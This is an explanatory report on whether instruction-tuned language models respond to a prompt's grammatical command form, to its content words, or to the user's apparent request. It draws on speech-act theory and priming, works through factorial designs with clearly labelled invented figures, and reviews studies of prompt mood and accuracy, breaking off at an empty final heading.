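# Do instruction-tuned language models respond to a prompt's command form or to the meaning of its words?

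## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An instruction-tuned language model is the kind of program that runs a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. A user types text, called the prompt, and the model replies. The user can express the same wish in different grammatical forms. For example, a user who wants a short story to end gloomily could paste in the draft and add an order ("Make the ending gloomy"), a statement of need ("I need the ending to be gloomy"), or a sentence that reads like part of a story ("The writer made the ending gloomy").

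The order would almost certainly get the user a darker ending. The statement of need very likely would too, although it is literally a report about the user and not a command. The effect of the narrative sentence is harder to predict. A chatbot might rewrite the ending, continue the narrative, discuss the writer's choice, or ask what the user wants. In any of these cases, its prose might also be darker than usual simply because the prompt contained the word "gloomy".

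All the lines contain "ending" and "gloomy" and differ mainly in the grammar around those words. The question is whether a model's output depends on the command form or on the words in the command. It may also depend on what the user seems to want, rather than on form or words alone. Researchers can rarely tell from a single reply, because an order to be gloomy and the word "gloomy" would both tend to make the reply gloomy. They therefore try to vary form and words separately.

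### From continuing text to carrying out requests

A language model works on tokens, the words and pieces of words into which software cuts a text. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, the program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

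$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers adjust them so that the model assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge collection of books, news articles, code and web forums. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

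Predicting text well takes more than knowing which words often appear together. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a base model has to represent what each character knows and wants. So some capacity for modelling people's intentions may already exist before anyone trains the model to be helpful.

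A base model continues the text of a prompt, which may not produce an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that when GPT-3, a base model, received the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," it produced more commands of the same kind, such as "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," and others about relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model tries to guess the pattern as if the prompt were text on a random webpage. A page that opens with such a command might well be a list of exercises, so the model continues with another one.

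A base model may also continue a question instead of answering it. According to *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter in Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book on training models with human feedback, a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. In both examples, the continuation keeps the prompt's grammatical form and theme. A base model can therefore be quite sensitive to the command form without obeying commands.

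Instruction tuning is the further training that turns continuation into reply. Developers collect instructions, pair each with a good response and train the model on the pairs. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, define the objective as an average over all *k* pairs. With *q* for an instruction and *r* for the response that belongs to it, the quantity to be made small is

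$$L(\theta)=-\frac{\log p_\theta(r_1\mid q_1)+\dots+\log p_\theta(r_k\mid q_k)}{k}$$

Training lowers this quantity by making each response more probable after its own instruction. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but the data are different. As the RLHF Book explains, developers also mask out the prompt's tokens, which excludes them from the loss, so the model learns to produce responses but not to predict what users ask.

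The formula has no term for grammar. A model could lower the loss by responding to the imperative form, by linking the verb "translate" to translations, or by using whatever in the prompt shows what its writer wanted. These cues mostly occur together in ordinary training data, and the objective does not favour one over another. Answering the question therefore requires evidence beyond knowledge of how developers train the models.

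A second stage often follows, in which the model learns from people's preferences. The standard historical example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built from GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example responses for a training set of some 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model to predict which output a person would prefer, then used its score as the reward in further training. Their stated aim was to make the model act on the user's intentions, both explicit ones, such as having an instruction followed, and implicit ones, such as not being told falsehoods. InstructGPT answered the moon-landing prompt with an account, suited to a child, of people going to the moon and taking pictures.

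OpenAI described this training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, and said it took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. If that description is right, most of the word associations learned in pretraining should remain afterward.

### The chat template

Before the user's text reaches a tuned model, software places it in a chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark who is speaking. The usual three roles are system, user and assistant. The system message holds standing instructions from whoever set up the chatbot, and the user normally does not see it. The user's turns hold what the user typed, and the assistant's turns hold the replies. Many templates end with a marker that opens a new assistant turn, and the model writes from there.

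Chat models still only continue a sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library. If a prompt lacks the marker that opens the assistant's turn, some models may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The choice of markers is arbitrary. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform much worse with the wrong set.

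In a novel, the opening example, "The writer made the ending gloomy", would be read as narration rather than a request. In a chat, it sits between a marker for the user's turn and a marker for the reply, and that layout alone suggests that somebody typed it to get a response. Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as a character in a dialogue that the model is completing, so that a reply reflects what such a character would say to such a user. They are unsure how fully this explains the behaviour of AI assistants, but it shows how a model that only predicts text could respond to a request that isn't phrased as a command.

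### Mood, content and force

Grammatical mood is the form of a clause. "Shut the door!" is imperative, "Is the door shut?" is interrogative, and "The door is shut" is declarative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* uses these three sentences to distinguish an utterance's content from its force. All three have the same content, that the door is shut. They differ in force, which is what the speaker does with the content. The speaker commands that the door be shut, asks whether it is, or asserts that it is. The philosopher John Searle wrote the analysis as *F(p)*, with *F* for the force and *p* for the content.

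Commands and assertions also differ in what has to change when the words don't match the facts. If a shopper's cart doesn't match the shopping list, the cart is wrong. A detective who follows the shopper and writes down each purchase may end up with an identical list, but if that list doesn't match the cart, the list is wrong. The command "Make the ending gloomy" is like the shopper's list, because the ending has to change to fit the words, while the assertion "The writer made the ending gloomy" is like the detective's.

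Mood is one sign of a sentence's force, along with context and tone of voice, but it does not always reveal that force. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin, who founded the study of speech acts, pointed out that the imperative "go" alone does not show whether the speaker is giving an order, advising or entreating. Similarly, "There is a bull in the field" may be a warning or a remark about the scenery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an example that is closely relevant to prompts. Someone who overhears "shut the door" cannot conclude that anyone has given a command, since the full sentence may have been "I intend to shut the door."

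Searle called an utterance a directive if the speaker uses it to try to get the hearer to do something. A directive can take any grammatical mood. "You're standing on my foot," said in a crowded subway, is normally a demand to move, and "Can you pass the salt?" is normally a request for salt. Searle explained such indirect requests through the conditions for a proper request, which include that the hearer is able to do the thing and that the speaker wants it done. The hearer can infer a request from a question about the first condition or a statement of the second. "I need the ending to be gloomy" states the second. "The writer made the ending gloomy" concerns neither condition, and it would be a request only if the speaker meant it as one and gave the hearer some way to tell.

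Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, apply this scheme to what people type into ChatGPT. In their classification, a user who wants a song translated can write "Translate the song," "I need this song translated" or "Can you translate this song?" The user can also type the fragment "translate song" or paste only the lyrics. Šekrst and Karlić count the fragment as an incomplete construction, though it could equally be a clipped imperative, since English marks the imperative with little more than a bare verb and a missing subject. Only 28% of the requests in their 2025 sample were imperatives. They argue that users have come to treat the model as competent to work out what is left unsaid.

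Developers also phrase instructions as descriptions. The RLHF Book and Hugging Face both illustrate the system message with a sentence telling the model that it is "a friendly chatbot who always responds in the style of a pirate." The sentence is grammatically a description, but developers use it as an instruction, and in Hugging Face's example the model replies in pirate talk.

Changing a sentence's mood may also change its content. Many linguists now hold that imperatives and questions have their own kinds of content, and that the content of an imperative is more like an entry on the hearer's to-do list than a proposition. Even without that theory, the lines about the gloomy ending differ in more than mood, because the third mentions a writer and puts the event in the past.

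### Priming

In psychology, priming occurs when exposure to one thing changes a person's response to the next without their intending it. In the classic demonstration, which David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt made prominent in the early 1970s, people see strings of letters and decide as fast as they can whether each is a real word. They recognise "nurse" sooner after "doctor" than after "bread." Lexical priming in a language model occurs when a word in the prompt makes itself or related words more likely in the reply, whether or not the user asked about it. The analogy is loose, because priming in people shows up as a difference in speed rather than in the probability of words. Some influence of this kind is to be expected in a language model, since it computes the probability of each word from the words before it. It is an open question how much of that influence remains when the words in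 the prompt have no bearing on the task.

### Three accounts

This report compares three views of what drives a tuned model's output. The names used for them here are shorthand and are not standard in the literature.

On the form account, the grammatical command itself triggers compliance. Tuning shows a model many commands followed by their execution, so the model might learn simply to act on imperative clauses. For the short story, this account predicts that the model will write a new version in response to "Make the ending gloomy" and will do so much less reliably in response to the other two lines.

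According to the word account, outputs follow from associations with the prompt's content words, the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that carry its subject matter. It predicts about as much gloom in the reply to the narrative sentence as in the reply to the order, since both contain "gloomy". GPT-3 and InstructGPT responded differently to the same words about the moon landing, which counts against a crude version of the account in which the associations are simply those of the base model. The account is more plausible if tuning adds new associations, for instance between the verb "explain" and explanations.

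According to the request account, the model infers what the user wants from the whole prompt and its setting, and a command is one cue among several. "Infers" means that the output follows the user's apparent wish even when the wording changes; it need not imply conscious understanding. On this account, the order and the statement of need should get much the same reply, while the reply to the narrative sentence should depend on the draft. If the draft ends happily, the sentence is false as a description, and the model may treat it as a request. If the draft ends with a funeral, the sentence is an ordinary remark, and the model should comment without rewriting anything.

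Developers say they aim for something like this. In the Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) warns of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. The assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask where necessary. Stating this aim is not evidence that the models achieve it. The request account is also hard to test, because almost any reply can look like a response to some wish. It can fail a test only if someone states beforehand what a reasonable reader would take the user to want.

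The accounts are compatible. A model might correctly infer that the user wants a summary and still write it in darker language because the word "gloomy" appeared somewhere in the prompt. It might also rely on the imperative when the rest of the prompt gives little indication of the task, but hardly at all when the context makes the request clear.

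## What a matched pair of prompts can and cannot show

Comparing the replies to "Make the ending gloomy" and "The writer made the ending gloomy" would not decide between the three accounts. If only the order yields a gloomy new ending, the reason could be its imperative form, as on the form account, or that the narrative sentence didn't ask for anything, as on the request account. If both endings turn out gloomy, either priming or an inferred request could explain it, and the comparison wouldn't show how gloomy the ending would have been without the added sentence.

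A matched pair differs in one chosen respect, so a single pair can vary the form or the words but not both. To see how the two combine, researchers have to try each form with each word, in a crossed or factorial design. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to psychological research with language models, describes a study that used Chinese prompts to simulate Chinese participants and English prompts to simulate Americans. The study didn't cross language with identity, so any difference between the groups could have come from either one. Only running both identities in both languages would separate the two effects.

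Crossing factors helps only if researchers choose the right ones. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on language models and crossed three factors, one of which was a short description of the model's assumed personality. The agreeable version read "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly." The paper acknowledges that this wording overlaps with several of the outcomes it measured, so an agreeable response could mean that the model followed the instruction or only that it reacted to the instruction's vocabulary.

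### Crossing form with words

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher gives a model the task "Write two sentences about a harbour," plus one sentence that differs between versions of the prompt. She collects many replies to each version. Readers who cannot see the prompts then mark each reply as gloomy or not. The table gives the percentage of gloomy replies.

| Added sentence | with "gloomy" | with "short" | Effect of the word |
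|---|---|---|---|
| Command: "Make them …" | 90% | 12% | 78 points |
| Statement: "My neighbour is …" | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Effect of the command | 60 points | 2 points | 58 points |

"Short" serves as the neutral word. After "My neighbour is short," a tenth of the replies are gloomy, presumably because harbours sometimes suggest fog and departures. "My neighbour is gloomy" raises the figure to 30%, although the neighbour has nothing to do with the harbour. Those 20 points are an estimate of lexical priming. In a command, the same change of word adds 78 points. The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

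$$(90-12)-(30-10)=78-20=58$$

If the word had the same effect wherever it appeared, the interaction would be about zero. An interaction of 58 points would rule out a simple word account, though priming would still have a measurable effect. A more elaborate word account could still explain the result if "make them" strengthened whatever adjective came next, but it would be hard to distinguish from the form account.

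Percentages can mislead here because they stop at 100. The same calculation can be done with odds, the chance of a gloomy reply divided by the chance of any other reply. The word multiplies the odds by about 4 in the statement and by 66 in the command, so the interaction appears on both scales.

A factorial design also yields main effects, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes. A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the levels of the other. The main effect of the word "gloomy" is 49 points, which describes neither row well.

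The neutral column matters because models differ in what they write by default. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared the grammatical structures in models' replies with those in the text they were replying to. The tuned models overlapped more than their base models did, both with that text and with unrelated texts. Once the overlap with unrelated texts was subtracted, the effect was smaller in the tuned models than in the base models. Similarly, a model that often describes harbours as melancholy would look strongly primed if the researcher tested only the "gloomy" prompt.

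"Short" may not be perfectly neutral either, since a very short sentence has less room to express gloom. A careful researcher would use several neutral words.

The 58 points still do not separate the form account from the request account, because "Make them gloomy" is both an imperative and a request. Separating them would take two more sentences. "I want them to be gloomy" is a request without an imperative, while "My neighbour's favourite song is 'Make Them Gloomy'" contains an imperative but requests nothing. The form account predicts much more gloom after the song title than after the stated wish, and the request account predicts the opposite. *Omni Demand Understanding* (2026), a benchmark for inferring what users want, similarly distinguishes two reasons why an assistant might respond when nobody has asked it for anything. The utterance may have the form of a request, or it may merely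 mention something the assistant could help with.

### A command that works against its own word

A command and a word in it can also have opposite effects. Suppose that "Do not make them gloomy" produces 20% gloomy replies (real experiments with negated commands come later). That is 70 points below "Make them gloomy," so the negation has an effect. But it is 8 points above "Make them short," so asking for no gloom produces slightly more of it than not mentioning gloom.

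Priming would explain the excess of replies marked gloomy, since the prohibition contains the word "gloomy," but so would scoring errors. A hasty reader might mark "The harbour was anything but gloomy" as gloomy, even though it obeys the command. The prompts also differ in that "Make them short" has no negation, so the researcher should add "Do not make them short."

### A request reported as a story

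Suppose the added sentence is "A writer was once asked to make them gloomy," and 55% of the replies are gloomy. This is well above the 30% for the gloomy neighbour and well below the 90% for the command.

Priming could produce this figure. The sentence contains the whole phrase "make them gloomy," and "them" seems to refer to the two sentences about the harbour, which ties the gloom to the task much more closely than a remark about a neighbour does. The model could also have inferred a request. The user had no obvious reason to mention the writer except as a hint, and people do make requests this way. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested AI agents that handle email, and one of its indirect ways of asking a question was to present it as something another person had asked.

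The percentage alone cannot show whether the model inferred a request or was primed by the gloomy words. Suppose it took the sentence as a request in about 42% of cases and wrote gloomily in 90% of those, then took it as an idle remark in the rest and wrote gloomily in 30% of them. The total would be 55%. A model that never detected a request but was strongly primed could give the same total. To distinguish the two, the researcher could add "I mention this only as trivia," which cancels the hint but leaves the gloomy words in place. If priming is the cause, the figure should stay near 55%, but if the model inferred a request, it should fall towards 30%. She would have to add the remark to the neighbour sentence too, in case it changes the tone by itself.

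### What else changes with the wording

Prompts meant to differ only in form usually differ in other ways too. Another difference is a confound if it varies along with the one under study and could explain the result by itself.

The chat template complicates the comparison because it hints at a request even when it contains a statement such as "My neighbour is gloomy." Šekrst and Karlić classified 98.4% of the prompts in their 2025 sample as directives of some kind. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct, a tuned model from Meta, only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model wrote a plausible user query, and by repeating this they collected 4 million instructions. It had evidently learned what normally follows that marker. The template may therefore make commands and statements look more alike than they would elsewhere, though this does not prove that the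 model reads every statement there as a request.

A model may also treat a narrative sentence such as "My neighbour is gloomy" as the opening of a story, and continue it by describing the neighbour's walk to the harbour in the same tone. The reply would then be gloomy without any request for gloom and without priming in the narrow sense. Counting the replies in which the neighbour appears would give some idea of how often this happens.

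Rewording a prompt to change one feature can also change others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied the models that score replies during preference training. They had a language model rewrite texts to change only one attribute, such as sentiment, but the model also corrected typos and altered other features, which biased the comparison. They then had each text rewritten a second time, back to its original sentiment, and compared the two rewritten versions, so that both had their typos corrected. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions. Some side effects of changing grammatical mood are not, because an English statement needs a subject and a statement of duty usually needs a word such as "should" or "must."

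Such words matter. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, found that swapping one modal verb for another could change accuracy by as much as 17 percentage points. Several studies discussed in later sections have this problem:

- In *RCScore* (Jang, Ahn and Shin, 2025), the declarative prompt adds "should" and the exclamative one adds emphasis.
- In *Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026), one declarative version turns an instruction into a list of what is disabled and what is required, which changes the layout too.
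- In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), the rule labelled imperative is grammatically a statement containing "requires," and the informational version leaves out what the law requires.

A quick reading may miss these changes. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested whether language models acting as judges noticed altered claims, such as "often" becoming "always." The models wrongly approved the same alteration 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite. A checklist sharply reduced the errors, which suggests that it is better to check for particular kinds of change than to ask whether two versions mean the same thing.

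Researchers also tend to leave another imperative in the prompt. Every version of the harbour example contains the command "Write two sentences about a harbour", so the example can show the effect of an added sentence's form, but not how a model behaves when nothing in the prompt is a command. Mason rewrote only three of about eleven imperative passages in a long Spanish prompt. Jang and colleagues kept labelled spaces for a "Solution" and an "Answer" under every wording, which makes the task fairly plain without any instruction. If a model then performs equally well with two wordings, the parts of the prompt that stayed the same may be responsible.

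Easy tasks can also hide a difference. If the task had been to write two sentences about a shipwreck, 85% of the replies might have been gloomy even with a neutral sentence in the prompt, so the word and the command together could have added at most 15 points. In one of Okamoto and colleagues' conditions, ten of the twelve models obeyed the rule every time. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ceiling by giving a model two contradictory commands and recording which one it follows. Very hard tasks have the opposite problem, because a model that nearly always fails has little room to do worse.

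Finally, a prompt's wording could influence the scoring as well as the reply. In Mason's study, the model under test scored its own output on 7 of the 22 measures. If a model can see the prompt when it rates how gloomy a reply is, the word "gloomy" in the prompt could affect the rating. Geng and colleagues used a separate model as judge and checked 200 of its decisions by hand.

### Checks for the studies that follow

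1. **Read the full prompts.** Labels such as "imperative" and "declarative" do not show which other words, or how much of the layout, changed with the mood.

2. **Look for all four combinations.** Without a neutral word in both forms, nobody can calculate the interaction. The form and request accounts also need a case where they disagree, such as a wish stated without an imperative.

3. **Compare the effect with ordinary variation in wording.** *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tried three wordings of a prompt that carried the same information, and the scores varied by between 1.3 and 13.3 percentage points, depending on the model and task. A 5-point difference between a command and a statement means little if two commands differ by 10.

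4. **Check the number of replies.** Okamoto and colleagues ran each prompt 25 times and put the 95% interval for a single rate at roughly 20 points wide. For a rate near 50% it would be almost twice that. With 25 replies per prompt, the 8-point excess after "Do not make them gloomy" would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The researcher would need about 160 replies per prompt to bring the margin down to 8.

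5. **Check position and context.** *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) ran each two-choice item in both orders and repeated the items with the background removed, to find out whether the models favoured an answer regardless of it. The harbour researcher could likewise put the added sentence before the task as well as after it, and run the task alone.

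6. **Ask whether the scores had room to move, and who assigned them.** If every wording scores close to 100%, the lack of a difference is not evidence that form has no effect.

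## The same task put as an order, a question or a statement

Researchers can test the effect of grammatical mood with a task that has known answers. They phrase the instruction as an order, a question or a statement, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged and count the correct answers. The form account predicts that orders will score highest. The request account predicts similar scores if every version makes the task clear, and the word account predicts similar scores if the content words stay the same. Equal scores would count against the form account but wouldn't distinguish between the other two.

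### Film reviews and yes-or-no questions

*The language of prompting* (2023) was an early controlled study of this kind. Leidinger and colleagues wrote 550 prompts by hand, changing one feature at a time: mood, tense, active or passive voice, modal verbs or synonyms. They tested the prompts on three base models (LLaMA 30B and two sizes of OPT) and on OPT-IML, the instruction-tuned version of OPT, in the same two sizes. All five models are weak by current standards. The six datasets involved judging whether film reviews were positive, answering questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

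To compare grammatical moods, they wrote matching sets of ten prompts. One trio was "Do you find this movie review positive?", "You find this movie review positive" and "Tell me if you find this movie review positive." The statement is an odd way to set the task because it asserts one of the two possible answers. A model that always answered in line with it would label every review positive.

Questions and orders generally scored higher than statements, but neither reliably beat the other. The table gives the tuned models' average accuracy on some of the datasets. SST and IMDB contain film reviews, BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, and RTE contains pairs of sentences for which the model must decide whether one follows from the other.

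| Tuned model and dataset | Order | Question | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-IML 1.3B, SST | 92.3% | 92.8% | 64.3% |
| OPT-IML 1.3B, IMDB | 92.9% | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| OPT-IML 30B, SST | 92.7% | 92.3% | 91.1% |
| OPT-IML 30B, IMDB | 87.5% | 89.9% | 71.3% |
| OPT-IML 30B, BoolQ | 64.8% | 63.4% | 65.7% |
| OPT-IML 30B, RTE | 70.2% | 69.6% | 68.0% |

The 28-point gap in the first row is weaker support for the form account than it looks, because scores varied widely from one statement to another. According to the appendix to *The language of prompting*, the smaller tuned model got 92.0% right on SST with "The label for this movie review is positive," but 35.8% with "This is a good movie." Three of the eight statements scored about 90% and the other five between 36% and 63%, while every question and order scored at least 90%. So a statement could work as well as an order, but it was much less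 dependable. The larger tuned model handled all eight statements on SST, though not on IMDB.

The smaller tuned model scored highest on IMDB, 97.6%, when the prompt was a statement, "This movie review makes people want to watch this movie." With the same prompt it scored 51.6% on SST, which also consists of opinions about films and where guessing would give about 50%. Leidinger and colleagues concluded that no sentence structure works best across models and tasks.

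Changing a prompt's vocabulary or tense sometimes affected accuracy more than whether it was a question or an order. For the larger tuned model on IMDB, accuracy differed by 2.4 points between questions and orders. Replacing "review" with "commentary" in the questions raised accuracy from 88.8% to 93.1%, and putting them in the past tense ("Did you find …") raised it from 89.9% to 96.1%, although neither change makes the task clearer to a human reader.

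If tuning taught models to act on imperatives, the advantage of orders over statements should be larger in the tuned models than in the base models. In most cases it wasn't much larger, and on several datasets it shrank. The clearest exceptions are the two large gaps in the table. On SST, the smaller model's accuracy with orders rose from 77% before tuning to 92% after, while its accuracy with statements stayed at about 64%. OPT-IML's training data included both film datasets, so the tuned models may have learned the usual ways of asking about these reviews rather than learning to follow commands in general.

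### Mathematics in four kinds of clause

For *RCScore*, Jang and colleagues used ten newer tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They added two sentences after each problem in four sets of mathematics and science problems. The first asked for a step-by-step solution and the second for an answer in a given format. They changed the clause type of both sentences but kept the main verbs, "solve" and "suggest."

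They reported that the style of the instruction could shift accuracy by up to 16.7 percentage points. That figure comes from one model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The exam has only 30 problems, so 16.7 points is a difference of five correct answers. The table shows the wordings and this model's results, followed by totals or averages over all ten models. MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems, and GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems.

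| Form | First sentence of the instruction | AIME, Qwen 2.5-72B | AIME, ten models | MATH-500, ten models | GSM8K, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | "The problem should be solved step by step." | 9 of 30 | 44 of 300 | 62.2% | 88.1% |
| Question | "Could you solve the problem step by step?" | 7 of 30 | 42 of 300 | 61.8% | 87.5% |
| Exclamation | "How important it is to solve the problem step by step!" | 4 of 30 | 45 of 300 | 61.3% | 87.6% |
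| Order | "Solve the problem step by step." | 7 of 30 | 43 of 300 | 62.8% | 88.3% |

The main gap, found with Qwen 2.5-72B, is between the statement and the exclamation, which did worst. The order came in between, with two fewer problems solved than the statement. Across all ten models, however, the four forms produced almost the same number of correct AIME answers, and the exclamation did marginally best.

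A gap of five problems out of 30 could also easily arise by chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during generation. Scores on small benchmarks like this one had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the best and worst of four runs with identical wording would differ by about 16 points on average. Jang and colleagues report one score per combination of model, wording and setting, and their headline result is the largest gap among 80 comparisons.

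The scores in the table come from runs that chose tokens with some randomness. Jang and colleagues also ran every prompt with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. With greedy decoding, Qwen 2.5-72B solved eight AIME problems with the question and six with each of the other forms, so the statement no longer had the highest score.

On the larger benchmarks, which are more informative, the average differences are no more than 1.5 points. A few models show bigger differences. Llama 3.2-3B solved 78.4% of the GSM8K problems when the prompt was an order and 71.8% when it was an exclamation, but the gap shrank to less than 2 points with greedy decoding. The fourth benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, is of little use here because no model got even 9% of its science questions right without the answer options, which Jang and colleagues had removed.

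These results give the form account little support, but they are not a demanding test of it. "The problem should be solved step by step" is grammatically a statement but still tells the reader what to do, and the exclamation hints at the same instruction. All four versions are therefore directives, so the request account predicts the near-equal results in the table. The problem itself also usually makes the task clear, with a question or a command such as "Find *x*."

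Jang and colleagues also scored how similar a model's four replies to a problem were in grammar, vocabulary and order of content, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averages ranged from 0.30 to 0.56 in the runs with randomness and from 0.38 to 0.74 with greedy decoding. The replies varied far more than the accuracy did. But the study did not compare them with replies from repeated runs of the same wording, and the higher scores under greedy decoding suggest that some of the variation came from chance.

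### Placing texts on a scale

In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) included grammatical mood among eight factors that might affect how a model places texts on an ordered scale, such as very negative to very positive. They tested mood on one tuned model, Qwen3-8B, using 200 test items from each of five datasets. The order began "Please perform Sentiment Classification task," and the statement began "You are performing Sentiment Classification task." The question asked what the sentiment was and which label the model would assign.

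Accuracy was about 56% with the order, 2.0 points higher on average with the statement (standard deviation 1.6), and 3.6 points lower with the question (standard deviation 4.5). The form account predicts the reverse for statements, though 2 points is four items in a set of 200. The statement describes the model as already doing the task, much like the system message that describes a chatbot as talking like a pirate.

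All three versions contained the order "Return label only without any other text." They also contained 10 to 25 example texts, each followed by its label, and ended with a new text and the word "Label:" for the model to complete. The examples alone would show most readers what to do. The experiment therefore compares three introductions to a prompt that always includes a command.

Other small changes to the prompt had larger effects than mood. Putting each text and its label on one line instead of two lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, and removing the colon after "Sentence" and "Label" lowered it by 5.5. These changes have nothing to do with commands, so the 3.6-point drop when the task was put as a question is weak evidence that the model responds to grammatical mood in particular.

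The question had one larger effect, which the accuracy scores don't show. Wang and colleagues checked how many predictions changed when they arranged the worked examples from the top of the scale to the bottom instead of in random order. About 26% changed when the prompt was a command, and about 20 percentage points more changed when it was a question. But arranging the examples from bottom to top produced almost no difference between the command and the question, so it is hard to say how the question affected the model.

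### The right answer in the wrong format

A model can understand a task and still fail to follow part of the instruction. Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) measured understanding and compliance separately in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*. They had eight tuned models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, sort 4,000 short news items into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. Each reply had to be in JSON, a format that other programs can read, and contain the category, a short supporting quotation and three key phrases from the item. They wrote a base prompt and three paraphrases with the same requirements, and ran each prompt three times.

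Most models usually chose the same category whichever wording they received, but the format of their replies was less stable. The table shows two of the models that changed most. "Usable JSON" is the share of replies from which a program could extract the data. "Same category" is the share whose category matched the reply to the base prompt, including replies with broken JSON if the category was still readable.

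| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, usable JSON | Qwen2.5-7B, same category | Llama-3-8B, usable JSON | Llama-3-8B, same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.6% | – | 94.7% | – |
| Paraphrase 1 | 31.2% | 94.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |
| Paraphrase 2 | 97.9% | 95.4% | 27.8% | 91.9% |
| Paraphrase 3 | 30.9% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 93.9% |

For an item about golf's Ryder Cup, for example, Qwen answered "Sports" both times, but after the first paraphrase it left out the brackets that make the three phrases a list. Chance doesn't explain such failures, because when Maiti and Chowdhury repeated the base prompt, Qwen produced usable JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the items. Mistral-7B and Hermes-3, by contrast, kept to JSON at least 96% of the time with every wording. Olmo-3-7B was unstable in both respects, and even with the base prompt it gave the same category in all three runs for only 34% of the items.

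Maiti and Chowdhury did not set out to vary grammatical mood, and it does not explain their results. The base prompt ("Classify the text") and the first paraphrase ("Read the news text") are both orders, yet the share of Qwen's replies that were usable fell from 98.6% with the base prompt to 31.2% with the paraphrase. The third paraphrase relies more on statements, such as "The output is only JSON," and Llama did very well with it while Qwen did badly.

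A difference in vocabulary fits Qwen's results better. The two prompts that worked contain the phrase "valid JSON object," while the two that failed use only "JSON." That would support the view that models respond to the meaning of the words rather than the command form, but four prompts are too few to establish it, and Llama's failures follow a different pattern.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) points out that automatic scoring rules often fail when a reply departs from the expected format. If a program looks for the answer after the word "Answer:", it may mark a correct solution without that word as wrong. Changing the prompt's grammatical mood could then appear to make a model worse at mathematics when it had only changed the layout of the reply. The paper instead uses a language model to judge whether the reply means the same as the correct answer.

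### Newer models

No comparable test of mood is known for the most capable current models. Wang and colleagues used ten models that they described as frontier models in June 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only to study the order of labels and examples.

The closest studies vary a prompt's tone rather than its form. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) tested four recent models and found that tone affected their accuracy, but in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with neutral prompts, while the smaller Flash Lite did best with polite and other moderate prompts.

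In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared prompts containing "Please" with prompts containing "I order." They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each question 100 times. According to a summary by Wharton, the business school that published the work, the change could move accuracy on a single question by up to 60 points in either direction, but the gains and losses appear to balance out overall. With 100 attempts per question, chance alone would hardly ever produce a 60-point difference.

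A sentence that begins "I order" is grammatically a statement but functions as a command, so this comparison doesn't test mood either. It does show that the average can stay the same even when the answers change a lot. The same could be true of Jang and colleagues' results, where the averages were nearly equal, since a model may solve different problems with each wording and still get about the same total.

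### What accuracy can reveal about form

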